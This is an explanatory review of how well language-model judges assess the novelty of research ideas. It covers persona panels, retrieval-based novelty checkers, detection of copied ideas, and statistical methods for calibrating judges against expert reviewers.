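Temperament alone can make reviewers differ. In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference with six types of reviewer: a careful expert, a harsh critic, a generous optimist, a harmonizer who sought consensus, a bluffer who sounded confident after reading only part of the paper, and a skimmer who made little effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash played all six, as well as the area chair who made the final decisions. Three reviewers assessed each of 60 ICLR 2025 papers.

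The area chair's decisions matched ICLR's for 55% of the 60 papers. The published figures imply that ICLR accepted 22 of them, so rejecting every paper would have matched 63% of the time. Agreement rose to 67% when the area chair could see a running rating of each reviewer's past performance, and to 70% when the reviewers could see their own ratings too. With only 60 papers, neither figure is reliably better than rejecting everything. Gemini, which acted as area chair, also rated the reviews, so the expert persona's high ratings show that Gemini scored that style of review highly, not that the expert's verdicts were more accurate.

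The bluffer and the skimmer also show a limit of role-play. A model can play a careless reviewer by ignoring part of a paper, but playing a better-read reviewer doesn't give it knowledge of papers it has never seen.

### Why five personas are not five experts

As with human experts, averaging reduces only the errors that judges do not share. Suppose that each of *k* judges has errors with variance *s*², and that the correlation between any two judges' errors on the same idea is *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is then

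*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

Adding judges reduces only the second term in the brackets. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 43% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Averaging five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of one judge's error variance, so the typical error is only about 8% smaller. Bao and colleagues use the same reasoning for scientific studies that share errors because they all rely on AI. In their formula, *k* studies whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent studies. If the formula is applied to judges, five personas with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and a thousand personas to only 1.25.

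The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and measuring the true value would require comparing each persona's verdicts with reliable expert labels. A high correlation is likely, though, because all the personas share one model's gaps in knowledge. Human experts share some blind spots too, but they have read different papers, so one may recognise an idea that the others think is new.

InnoEval's results suggest that different personas have less correlated errors than repeated calls with the same prompt, because adding personas kept helping for longer than adding repeated calls did. But less correlated errors don't always make a panel more accurate. Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Their average then has an error variance of 0.84. Now suppose each judge gets a persona that adds independent random errors with a variance of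 1, perhaps by making it skim. The correlation falls to 0.4, but each judge's error variance doubles to 2, and the error variance of the average rises to 1.04, which is higher than that of a single original judge.

Assigning personas at random can add errors of this kind. If one idea gets three harsh reviewers and another gets three generous ones, the second may score higher just because of its reviewers. Using the same panel for every idea avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the personas share, such as a tendency to overrate generated ideas.

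### How to isolate the effect of the role

A fair test would have the same model judge the same ideas, with the same human labels, under four conditions:

- No role: the prompt contains only the task, the definition of novelty and the output format.
- Generic expert: the prompt adds that the model is an expert researcher.
- Matching professor: the prompt adds that the model is a professor in the idea's field.
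- Wrong-field professor: the prompt adds that the model is a professor in an unrelated field.

A test of whether the role matters would have to keep everything else the same, including the standard for judging novelty and any earlier papers supplied. None of the roles should mention strictness, experience with particular papers or what to value in an idea. Researchers would also need to word each role in several ways, because a single wording might have an effect unrelated to the role.

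The ideas should come from several fields, so that each professor persona matches only some of them. The model could judge the same set of chemistry and ecology ideas twice, once as a chemistry professor and once as an ecology professor. If the phrase "professor of chemistry" only makes the model more generous, scores will rise in both fields. If it helps the model recall relevant work, the ranking should improve mainly for the chemistry ideas.

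| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the matching professor ranks ideas better than no role | Naming the field helps the model use relevant knowledge |
| Both professors rank ideas better than no role and the generic expert | The title helps, whatever the field |
| All three roles help equally | Any expert role helps, or any extra text does |
| Average scores change but rankings do not | The role affects only how generous the judge is |

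Any effect of the professor prompt could plausibly come from the extra text rather than the role. Hu and colleagues found that for models trained on another model's written reasoning, nearly any persona helped with reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. A fifth prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would help separate the two effects.

The test would also have to be fairly large. Suppose the judge correctly picks the more novel of two ideas 70% of the time without a role and 75% of the time as a matching professor. If it is right only with the professor prompt on 10% of pairs and only without a role on 5%, researchers would need about 470 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A test on one of the 154-pair sets that Sternlicht and colleagues used would probably miss it.

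## Does access to the literature or more reasoning make the judge reliable?

Retrieval can add to what a model knows about earlier work, which calling it a professor can't do. A program searches for related papers and gives them to the judge along with the idea. This should help most when an idea is old but the model never learned of the earlier paper or can't recall it. More reasoning might also help, by letting the model compare the idea more carefully with what it knows. So far, neither has made judges reliable. Retrieval helps a judge recognise copied ideas, but is much less help in recognising ideas that are merely unimaginative.

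### Copies that reviewers missed

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that 50 research documents written by language models were copied and to find the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from the idea generator that Si and colleagues built for their 2024 study. The other 14 were published showcase examples, four from that study and ten from The AI Scientist.

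They found substantial copying in 12 documents (24%), and the earlier papers' authors confirmed it. The share was 36% when cases in which those authors could not be reached were included. One showcase proposal was to estimate a language model's uncertainty by linking several of its answers in a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed that a 2023 paper described the same procedure, step by step, in different words.

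Experts who expect copying may overestimate it. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered the experts' similarity scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, though the 24% already reflects these corrections. The study also had no human-written proposals, so it can't show whether models copy more than people do.

Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers and tested whether two models could detect the copying.

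| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The original paper, supplied in the prompt | 88.8% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Both models did much better with a search, and better still when they didn't have to find the original. The main difficulty was therefore finding the right paper. Since all 480 proposals were copies, the test doesn't measure how often the models would mistake an original idea for a copy.

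### What an empty search means

A search that finds no match can't prove that an idea is new, and the remaining risk can be large. Suppose that 30 of 100 ideas are copies, and that a check catches 60% of copies and never flags an original idea. It removes 18 copies, but 12 of the remaining 82 ideas are still copies, so the share of copies falls only from 30% to about 15%.

Checks used in practice may do worse. The check built into the generator from the 2024 study discards only about 1% of proposals. Every document the experts considered a direct copy had already passed an automated check of this kind.

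### Inside a retrieval-based judge

In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) tried to improve both the search and the comparison. Their Idea Novelty Checker works in five steps, illustrated here with the idea of detecting when a language model is unsure by asking it the same medical question in several languages and comparing the answers.

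1. Collect papers. A language model turns the idea into keywords and possible titles, which the checker uses to search Semantic Scholar. A second search looks for passages in papers that resemble the whole idea.
2. Filter by similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The checker keeps the 100 papers closest to the idea.
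3. Re-rank by facet. A language model compares each paper's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation with the idea's. A paper on detecting uncertain medical answers by another method would rank above one on translating medical questions. The top ten papers remain.
4. Compare. The model reads the idea alongside the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, with 15 examples of ideas that experts have already judged.
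5. Decide. The model calls the idea novel if it differs from all ten papers in purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new area.

The final rule is easy to satisfy. The example would pass if none of the ten papers compared answers across languages, even if comparing repeated answers in one language were routine.

In the developers' own test of 32 ideas, the checker agreed with the experts on 81% and the prompt from Si and colleagues' generator on 78%, a difference of one idea. Shahid and colleagues describe this as about 13% higher agreement, based on kappa (0.59 against 0.52). Two of the paper's authors had labelled both the examples in the checker's prompt and the test ideas, which they acknowledge may have favoured their checker. The test did not measure search quality, because every prompt received the same ten papers for each idea.

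A separate test compared two versions of a novelty checker on 58 ideas, none of which were novel. The full version, which ranked papers by facet, rejected 90% of the ideas, while a version that ranked papers by general relevance rejected only 14%. On average, the two versions shared eight of their ten papers. Either the other two papers were often decisive, or small changes in the evidence made the verdict very unstable. The test can't show whether the full checker was too strict, because a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

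### Checking finished papers

The pipeline by Afzal and colleagues assesses full manuscripts. It collects the papers the manuscript cites, adds others from five keyword searches, and narrows them to 20 by similarity and re-ranking. GPT-4.1 extracts each paper's problem, methods, results and novelty claims, and organises them into an overview of the field. It then compares each of the manuscript's contributions with the closest earlier work and writes a short assessment.

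On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the pipeline reached the same conclusion about novelty as a human reviewer in 75.3% of cases, while two human reviewers of the same paper agreed in 62.8%. However, Afzal and colleagues had designed the prompt after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. They also used GPT-4.1 both to rewrite the reviewers' comments as reference assessments and to judge whether the conclusions matched. In a more independent check, three doctoral students preferred the pipeline's assessment in 36% of comparisons with a human one and called 41% ties.

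Most of the improvement came from redesigning the prompt, which raised agreement from 24.7% with a simple prompt to 71.5%. Extracting the papers' details and organising them into an overview added only 3.8 points.

The pipeline also relied heavily on each manuscript's reference list to find papers. Keyword searches alone found only 32% of the ten papers that the full pipeline ranked highest. A generated idea may have no reference list, or an unreliable one, so the search is harder when judging ideas than when judging manuscripts.

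### Measuring how crowded the literature is

Novelty can also be estimated without asking a language model for a verdict. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, convert an idea and millions of abstracts into embeddings and measure how crowded the idea's surroundings are. Their method, Relative Neighbor Density, first calculates the average distance from the idea to its 50 nearest papers. It then does the same for each of the idea's 100 nearest papers:

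novelty score = percentage of the 100 papers whose average distance is no greater than the idea's

If the idea's average distance is 0.30, and 82 of the 100 papers have an average of 0.30 or less, the score is 82, meaning the idea lies in a sparser area than most of its neighbours. Comparing the idea with its neighbours accounts for papers being packed more closely in some fields than in others.

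Wang and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not novel. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.820 in computer science, 0.765 in medicine and 0.795 on a set that mixed the two fields. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.813 in computer science when given ten related papers, but only 0.546 when given reviewing guidelines instead. In medicine, it reached 0.616 even with related papers.

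These tests were probably too easy. The novel papers were recent, while the others were old and highly cited, such as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Famous papers have many successors, so a search easily finds similar work. An old idea that nobody followed up could have few similar papers and look new. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases, such as recently rejected papers, would be a harder test.

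Liu and Zhai tested the method by changing the pool of prior work. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the pool lowered that paper's score 99% of the time. When they instead spread a quarter of its claims across several other papers, the score fell only 53% of the time, so the method often misses overlap that is scattered across the literature.

A language model with a structured search did better at detecting overlap scattered across several papers. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that bases its assessments on retrieved papers instead of the model's memory. In Liu and Zhai's test on 100 papers, it identified every exact copy and 76–78% of cases in which a paper's claims were spread across others, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. This is strong evidence that retrieval can work, but the system searched only one or two thousand papers at a time, which is much easier than searching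 the whole literature.

Some developers combine a language model's own estimate of novelty with a score based on similarity to retrieved papers. *LigBench* (2026) gives the similarity score a weight of 0.7 and the model's estimate a weight of 0.3.

### Adding search to an ordinary judge

Sternlicht and colleagues retested the judges from their prompt experiments on the same ideas, this time giving them five retrieved abstracts per idea. When the judges compared human ideas with generated ones, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.6%, though about a third of that gain came from fewer ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 12 points. None of the other four judges improved, and GPT-5.4 lost about five points, possibly by chance.

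Five abstracts might not be enough, so Sternlicht and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with very high reasoning and unlimited searches. Judging ideas one at a time, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with the ordinary retrieval set-up, at about a tenth of the cost. The paper reports no test of GPT-5.6 Sol without search, so searching may have improved its score even though it remained below Claude's. The result does show that a newer model with unlimited search is not necessarily a better judge than a cheaper alternative.

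### More time to think

Lowering the reasoning setting from high to low reduced the judges' scores by at most seven points and usually made little difference. GPT-5.4 improved by six points when it judged ideas one at a time, because it had been too strict and became more lenient with less reasoning. The published scores imply that it accepted 88 of the 154 human ideas in the mixed set, up from 70, and three of the 154 generated ones, up from none.

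Reasoning also did little for judges that score ideas on a five-point scale. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the ideas and related papers from RINoBench. The best macro-F1 was 0.171, slightly below the 0.185 expected from choosing among the five levels at random. In a separate test of open models, asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly helped some models and had inconsistent effects on others.

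A model's reasoning may contain more information than its scores do. Schopf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' scores from a model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. The classifier's macro-F1 ranged from 0.200 to 0.252 across nine open models, higher than with any prompt they tried. But it was trained on labelled examples, which most of the prompted judges had not seen. Much of the information was also already there before the reasoning began. Averaged over the nine models, a classifier scored 0.200 at the start of the reasoning and 0.223 at the end.

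### Specialised judges against a plain prompt

Sternlicht and colleagues also compared plain prompts with two specialised judges, the Idea Novelty Checker and The AI Scientist's novelty check. The table shows results for the mixed set, with the numbers of accepted ideas calculated from the published F1 scores.

| Judge | Human ideas accepted (of 154) | Generated ideas accepted (of 154) | Macro-F1 | Total cost |
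|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain prompt | 111 | 1 | 0.854 | $2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI Scientist check | 139 | 54 | 0.772 | $82.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Idea Novelty Checker | 139 | 89 | 0.642 | $30.66 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 88 | 3 | 0.766 | $4.77 |
| GPT-5.4, AI Scientist check | 23 | 0 | 0.481 | $28.41 |
| GPT-5.4, Idea Novelty Checker | 142 | 117 | 0.526 | $31.10 |

The plain prompts here used low reasoning, the cheapest option. They scored 8 to 29 points higher than the specialised judges across the mixed and human-only sets.

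The specialised judges made very different mistakes. The Idea Novelty Checker accepted most of the generated ideas with either model, probably because it defines novelty generously. The AI Scientist's check was lenient with Claude Opus 4.6 but extremely strict with GPT-5.4, so changing the model inside a tool can matter as much as changing the tool.

### How search results mislead a judge

Retrieval raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on the mixed set only from 0.705 to 0.725, but it changed many verdicts in both directions. Sternlicht and colleagues report that 22 correct verdicts became wrong. Judging from the scores, 25 wrong ones became correct. To exclude random variation, they examined ten of the 22 in which all three calls had changed.

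In some of these cases, the search found a separate paper for each part of an idea, which made the combination seem unoriginal. One human idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. A reviewer had praised the combination, and without retrieval GPT-5.4 also considered it new. After reading a paper on each method, it called the idea a direct combination of existing ingredients. A single similar paper could have the same effect. GPT-5.4 dismissed a study of how visual errors spread among several AI agents after reading one about errors that build up within a single model.

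The opposite mistake occurred when no retrieved paper covered the whole idea. ChemoSense, a generated proposal, described a system that would learn about taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 rejected it as a broad combination of known components. The search then found papers on predicting smells, predicting tastes and matching recipes to pictures, but none that combined everything in the proposal. GPT-5.4 took this as evidence that the proposal was new.

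The retrieval prompt may have encouraged both mistakes by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided. A judge that applies this definition literally will give too much weight to the search results and ignore what it learned in training. Search results can also conflict with other material in the prompt, as they did with the scientists' own hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' persona test.

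Systems that calculate novelty from search results can also score an idea too high when the search misses similar work. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), an algorithm gave one idea a novelty score of 9.79 because a poor search had found little similar work. For another idea, where the search had worked well, the algorithm's score was 5.53 and the experts' was 5.50.

### Why the developers' own tests look better

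Bias against other people's tools is unlikely to explain the Idea Novelty Checker's poor results, because four of its six developers co-wrote the study by Sternlicht and colleagues. In the developers' test, experts judged whether an idea differed from ten supplied papers, while Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference. ChemoSense could reasonably pass the first test and fail the second.

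The ideas also lacked novelty for different reasons. Gupta and Pruthi's disguised papers and Liu and Zhai's planted copies each had a source, and finding it was enough to show that the idea was not new. Many of the generated ideas that Sternlicht and colleagues used were vague combinations of familiar methods, with no single source. To reject these, a judge has to recognise that the combination is obvious, and reading five more abstracts may not help it do that.

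The judges also differed in how much a search could help them. The Idea Novelty Checker used GPT-4o, while Sternlicht and colleagues used newer models, which can probably recall more of the literature without a search. Sternlicht and colleagues also excluded papers published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the conference deadline, to keep a judge from finding an early version of the paper it was assessing. Reviewers could have known of relevant work from those months that the search could not return. This may have hidden some of the benefit of retrieval for human ideas, but it matters less for the generated ones, which mostly recombined older methods.

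## What would calibration against human reviewers require?

Searching the literature and reasoning for longer can change a judge's verdicts, but a user still needs to know how often those verdicts are wrong. Calibration measures the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same ideas. The user can then correct some of the errors and allow for the rest. The statistics are well understood, and the main difficulty is getting enough good expert verdicts.

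### Whose novelty, and as of when?

Researchers have to define "novel" before anyone labels an idea. Bao and colleagues measured novelty against the background supplied with each hypothesis, while Sternlicht and colleagues used the standard of a top conference. Researchers can't use labels collected under one definition to measure a judge's errors under another.

The definition should also specify a date. If the judge assesses an idea as of March 2026, the experts should disregard later work and the judge's search tool should not return any. Experts who label the idea long afterwards may find it hard to disregard later work, because an idea that was surprising in March can seem obvious by December.

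The judge shouldn't have had access to the experts' verdicts either. Sternlicht and colleagues tested models whose training data ended before the ICLR 2026 submission deadline. OpenReview released the reviews about two months after that deadline, so the models could not have been trained on them.

### Choosing and labelling the ideas

The labelled ideas should be a random sample of those the judge will score, including generated ideas if it will score any. For example, if the judge will screen 4,000 raw ideas, its error rates on the 200 finalists may be misleading, because earlier screening has already removed the obvious failures.

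A random sample may contain very few novel ideas. If 5% of the ideas are novel, a sample of 200 will include about ten, too few to estimate reliably what share of novel ideas the judge accepts. Researchers can include more novel ideas by sampling more heavily from those the judge accepted, but they then have to weight the results to account for each idea's chance of selection.

At least three experts should label each idea independently, because single verdicts on novelty are noisy. The experts should not know who wrote the idea or how the model rated it. All ideas should follow the same template, and experts who call an idea old should name the earlier work.

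Calibration against human reviewers takes a lot of their time. Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues spent about half an hour on each idea. At that rate, three labels for each of 200 ideas would take about 300 hours. Common practice falls well short of this, at least in medicine, where *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators per study.

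### Freezing the judge

Researchers should use some of the labelled ideas to develop the judge and keep the rest for a final test. Before that test, they need to fix the model version, the prompt, the search tool, the number of calls, the treatment of ties and the pass mark.

When a team tries many prompts, the best score can be high by chance. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and each is tried on its own set of 50 pairs, the best will score about 73% on average. The chosen prompt therefore needs a final test on separate ideas. If the team adjusts the prompt after seeing the final results, those ideas become development data, and the team needs new ideas for the test.

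Researchers who change the judge's model or prompt have to test it again, but they don't always need new labels, since they can run the new judge on ideas that experts have already labelled. Changing the idea generator takes more work, because the new ideas may be unlike the old ones and experts have to label a fresh sample.

### What rescaling can repair

The simplest correction is to adjust the judge's scores to match the experts' average. In the physics study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored machine-written proposals 0.96 points higher than the physicists did, but human-written ones only 0.07 points higher. Subtracting the same number from every score would leave the machine-written proposals overrated relative to the human-written ones. Subtracting each group's own difference would reproduce the physicists' averages for both, but this requires knowing whether a person or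 a machine wrote each proposal, and a conference often doesn't know that.

Rescaling corrects inflated scores, but it can't fix a wrong ranking or add distinctions the judge didn't make. If a judge gives a 3 to both a worthless idea and a decent one, any rescaling rule will give both the same new score.

### Correcting a yes/no judge

For a judge that answers only "novel" or "not novel", two error rates are enough to correct the overall result. Sensitivity is the share of truly novel ideas that the judge calls novel. Specificity is the share of ideas that are not novel that it correctly rejects. The judge's "novel" verdicts include correct acceptances and false ones:

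observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

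Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 labels 800 of 1,000 generated ideas novel. If its specificity is 0.4, the true share of novel ideas is (0.8 + 0.4 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.4 − 1), or 67%. The judge has accepted 600 of the 667 novel ideas and 200 of the 333 others. If its specificity is 0.3, the true share is 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%, so a difference of 0.1 in specificity changes the result by 17 percentage points.

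The correction adjusts the total but doesn't show which of the 800 accepted ideas are false positives. It doesn't help a research system choose ideas, but it might help someone compare two systems.

### How many labels are enough?

The researchers have to estimate specificity from labelled ideas. If a judge correctly rejects 40 of 100 ideas that are not novel, the 95% interval for its specificity is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The true share in the example could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, even if the sensitivity is exactly 0.9. With only 25 such ideas and the same rejection rate, the range would be from under 10% to about 80%.

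Researchers could instead have experts label a random sample of the ideas, without using the judge, and report the share labeled novel. The table compares the 95% margins of error for the two methods when the true share is two-thirds. These margins hold if the expert labels are correct, half of the ideas used to test the judge are novel, and the judge has scored an unlimited number of further ideas.

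| Ideas labelled by experts | Experts alone | Judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.4 | Judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9 points | ±24 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±17 points | ±5 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±12 points | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±8 points | ±2 points |

An estimate that uses the weaker judge needs nearly seven times as many expert labels to be as precise as one based on expert labels alone, because the formula divides every error by 0.3. Even the good judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by only about 30%.

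Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected verdicts are more precise than the same number of human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and 85% is enough only when half of the items are truly positive. None of the seven judges they tested on votes about chatbot answers met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

The labels can also be wrong. If the panel's majority verdict is wrong about 10% of the ideas, even a perfect judge will appear to be wrong about that 10%, and the formula would then "correct" verdicts that were right.

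### Separate error rates for human and generated ideas

Calibration should measure the judge's error rates separately for each group of ideas, because applying one set of rates to every group can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points, which wrongly excluded a Gemma lead.

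The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Novelty judges have the same weakness. Sternlicht and colleagues' published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6, judging ideas one at a time, accepted about 28 of the 145 less novel human ideas as novel, but only 4 of the 154 less novel generated ones. Its specificity was therefore about 81% for human ideas and 97% for generated ones. Suppose 30% of a new set of generated ideas are novel and the judge recognises novel ones as often as it does in human work. It would call 26% of the set novel. Correcting that figure with the specificity for human ideas would give an estimate of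 11% instead of the true 30%.

The assumption about novel generated ideas may also be wrong. The benchmark contains no generated ideas labelled as novel, so it can't show how often a judge would recognise one. A calibration study has to include such ideas, so experts would probably have to label many ideas from a strong generator.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a judge's verdicts without assuming that they are accurate. The judge scores all the ideas and experts score a random sample. The average difference between them on the sample then corrects the judge's average on the rest. The form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) adds a weight, λ, for the judge's scores:

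estimate = λ × judge's average on unlabelled ideas + experts' average on labelled ideas − λ × judge's average on labelled ideas

Suppose the judge gives 2,000 unlabelled ideas an average novelty score of 6.8. On 100 labelled ideas, the judge averages 6.6 and the experts 5.1. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6.8 + 5.1 − 6.6 = 5.3. The judge's upward bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's averages. The difference between those averages is evidence that the labelled ideas happened to be slightly less novel than the rest. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased.

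The weight determines how much the judge's random errors matter. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos describes a way to choose it from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged ideas, the variance of the estimate is

variance with experts alone × (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. At a correlation of 0.35, the highest that Bao and colleagues found for the judges they prompted, 100 expert labels become worth about 114. At 0.7 they are worth 196, and at 0.9 about 526. If a team with the 0.35 judge simply set λ to 1, and the judge's scores varied as much as the experts', its 100 labels would be worth only about 77.

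The method also works for yes/no verdicts. With 200 labels, the weaker judge in the table above gives a margin of about 6 points, which is slightly narrower than the margin from expert labels alone and much narrower than the 17 points from the error-rate formula.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the error-rate formula, because the labelled ideas may contain a different share of novel ones than the ideas being scored. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of the ideas being scored are novel but only a quarter of the labelled ones are, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives an estimate of 40% instead of 50%. The error-rate formula gives 50% if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

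That condition is doubtful for novelty, given that Claude Opus 4.6 had different results on human and generated ideas. A safer approach is to label a random sample from each group being compared and use prediction-powered inference within each group. In Fiedler's biology example, this method put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, which it put at about 15 points.

Researchers can also choose which ideas to label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes collecting more of the labels on items where the model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. This would save few labels if the judge is confidently wrong about novelty.

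### May the judge replace an expert?

Some teams have the more practical question of whether another expert would be any better than the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that uses at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one expert, and measure how closely that expert and the judge each match the remaining experts on every idea.
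2. Count how often the judge matches them at least as well as the expert does, and how often the expert matches them at least as well as the judge does.
3. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the expert's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 20 percentage points when the raters are experts.
4. Repeat this for each expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

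The test can be too easy when the labels are noisy scores. Suppose three experts' ratings follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.36, roughly that of conference scores. A judge that gave every idea the average score would be closer to the other two experts than the third expert was on about 56% of ideas. With the 20-point allowance and 100 ideas, this judge would usually pass, even though it doesn't distinguish between ideas at all. Novelty judges already tend to give nearly every idea a middling score, so they could pass this way too.

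A dataset of summary ratings used by Calderon and colleagues shows a similar pattern. Mistral 7B's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human ratings, the lowest of six models, yet it matched or beat individual raters most often (62% of the time). GPT-4o had the highest correlation, 0.54, but matched or beat raters only 48% of the time. No model passed the basic version of the test on these summaries. Calderon and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to some scores being much more common than others, and offer a version of the test that adjusts for this.

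Peer review poses another difficulty because different people review each paper. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same raters label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and recalculates the panel's chance-corrected agreement. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough.

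The judge that always gives the average score would fail this test. In the example above, replacing one expert with it would cut agreement from 0.36 to 0.18, and the largest acceptable drop is 0.064. But the acceptable drop grows as human agreement falls, so the same judge could pass once human agreement was below about 0.17. Omar and colleagues found that a judge answering at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The reliability of the novelty ratings in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues was probably only about 0.15, so data like those would not be suitable. The researchers would first need a clearer definition of novelty or better-matched experts.

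Omar and colleagues tried their test on 20 datasets, none of which concerned research novelty. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 with each judge's best prompt. Results varied so much between tasks that passing on one is weak evidence that a judge can assess novelty. A pass also wouldn't rule out a bias that the judge shares with the experts.

### What to report

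According to recent guidance, a judge's raw scores are not enough. Fiedler recommends reporting whether and how the results were corrected, the number of labelled items, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. Studies that compare systems should also report how much the judge's accuracy differs between them. If the accuracy differs a lot, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

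The healthcare review found that the largest gap in how researchers validate LLM judges was in testing for bias. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers best practices for using language models as judges, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist. Under the checklist, authors should state whether the model evaluated other models' output directly or labelled text that no model had written. Authors of papers on idea generation often need to answer "both", since the judge scores human ideas as well.

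A report on novelty judgments should also define novelty and give the cut-off date, the exact prompt, and separate error rates for human and generated ideas. Without these, readers can't tell whether the error rates apply to their own ideas.

### Training a judge on expert labels

Corrections leave the judge's individual verdicts as they were. Training on expert labels can improve the verdicts themselves, including the ranking.

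Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on their survey of scientists. Each training example was a pair of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, so it didn't matter whether that scientist was generous or strict overall. The model learned to give the preferred hypothesis a higher score, with a wider gap when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On new pairs, it picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science.

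These are good results for such noisy labels. If the ratings are about as reliable as conference scores, even a perfect judge would reach only about 70%. But the gain from training is modest, since o4-mini Deep Research reached 61% in direct comparisons without training on the ratings.

The amount of data also mattered. Models trained on one field beat a general model in biology, social science and medicine, but not in chemistry, which had far fewer papers in the survey. Few research teams could collect thousands of expert ratings in a narrow field.

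Schopf and colleagues' method, Think-Probe-Respond, needed much less training. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses the classifier that predicts experts' scores from the model's internal activations. The model first reasons about an idea using verbal descriptions of the five novelty levels, without seeing their numbers. The classifier then picks a level, and the model writes a justification for it. The method improved macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% over the best alternative for each model, and it beat training the language model directly.

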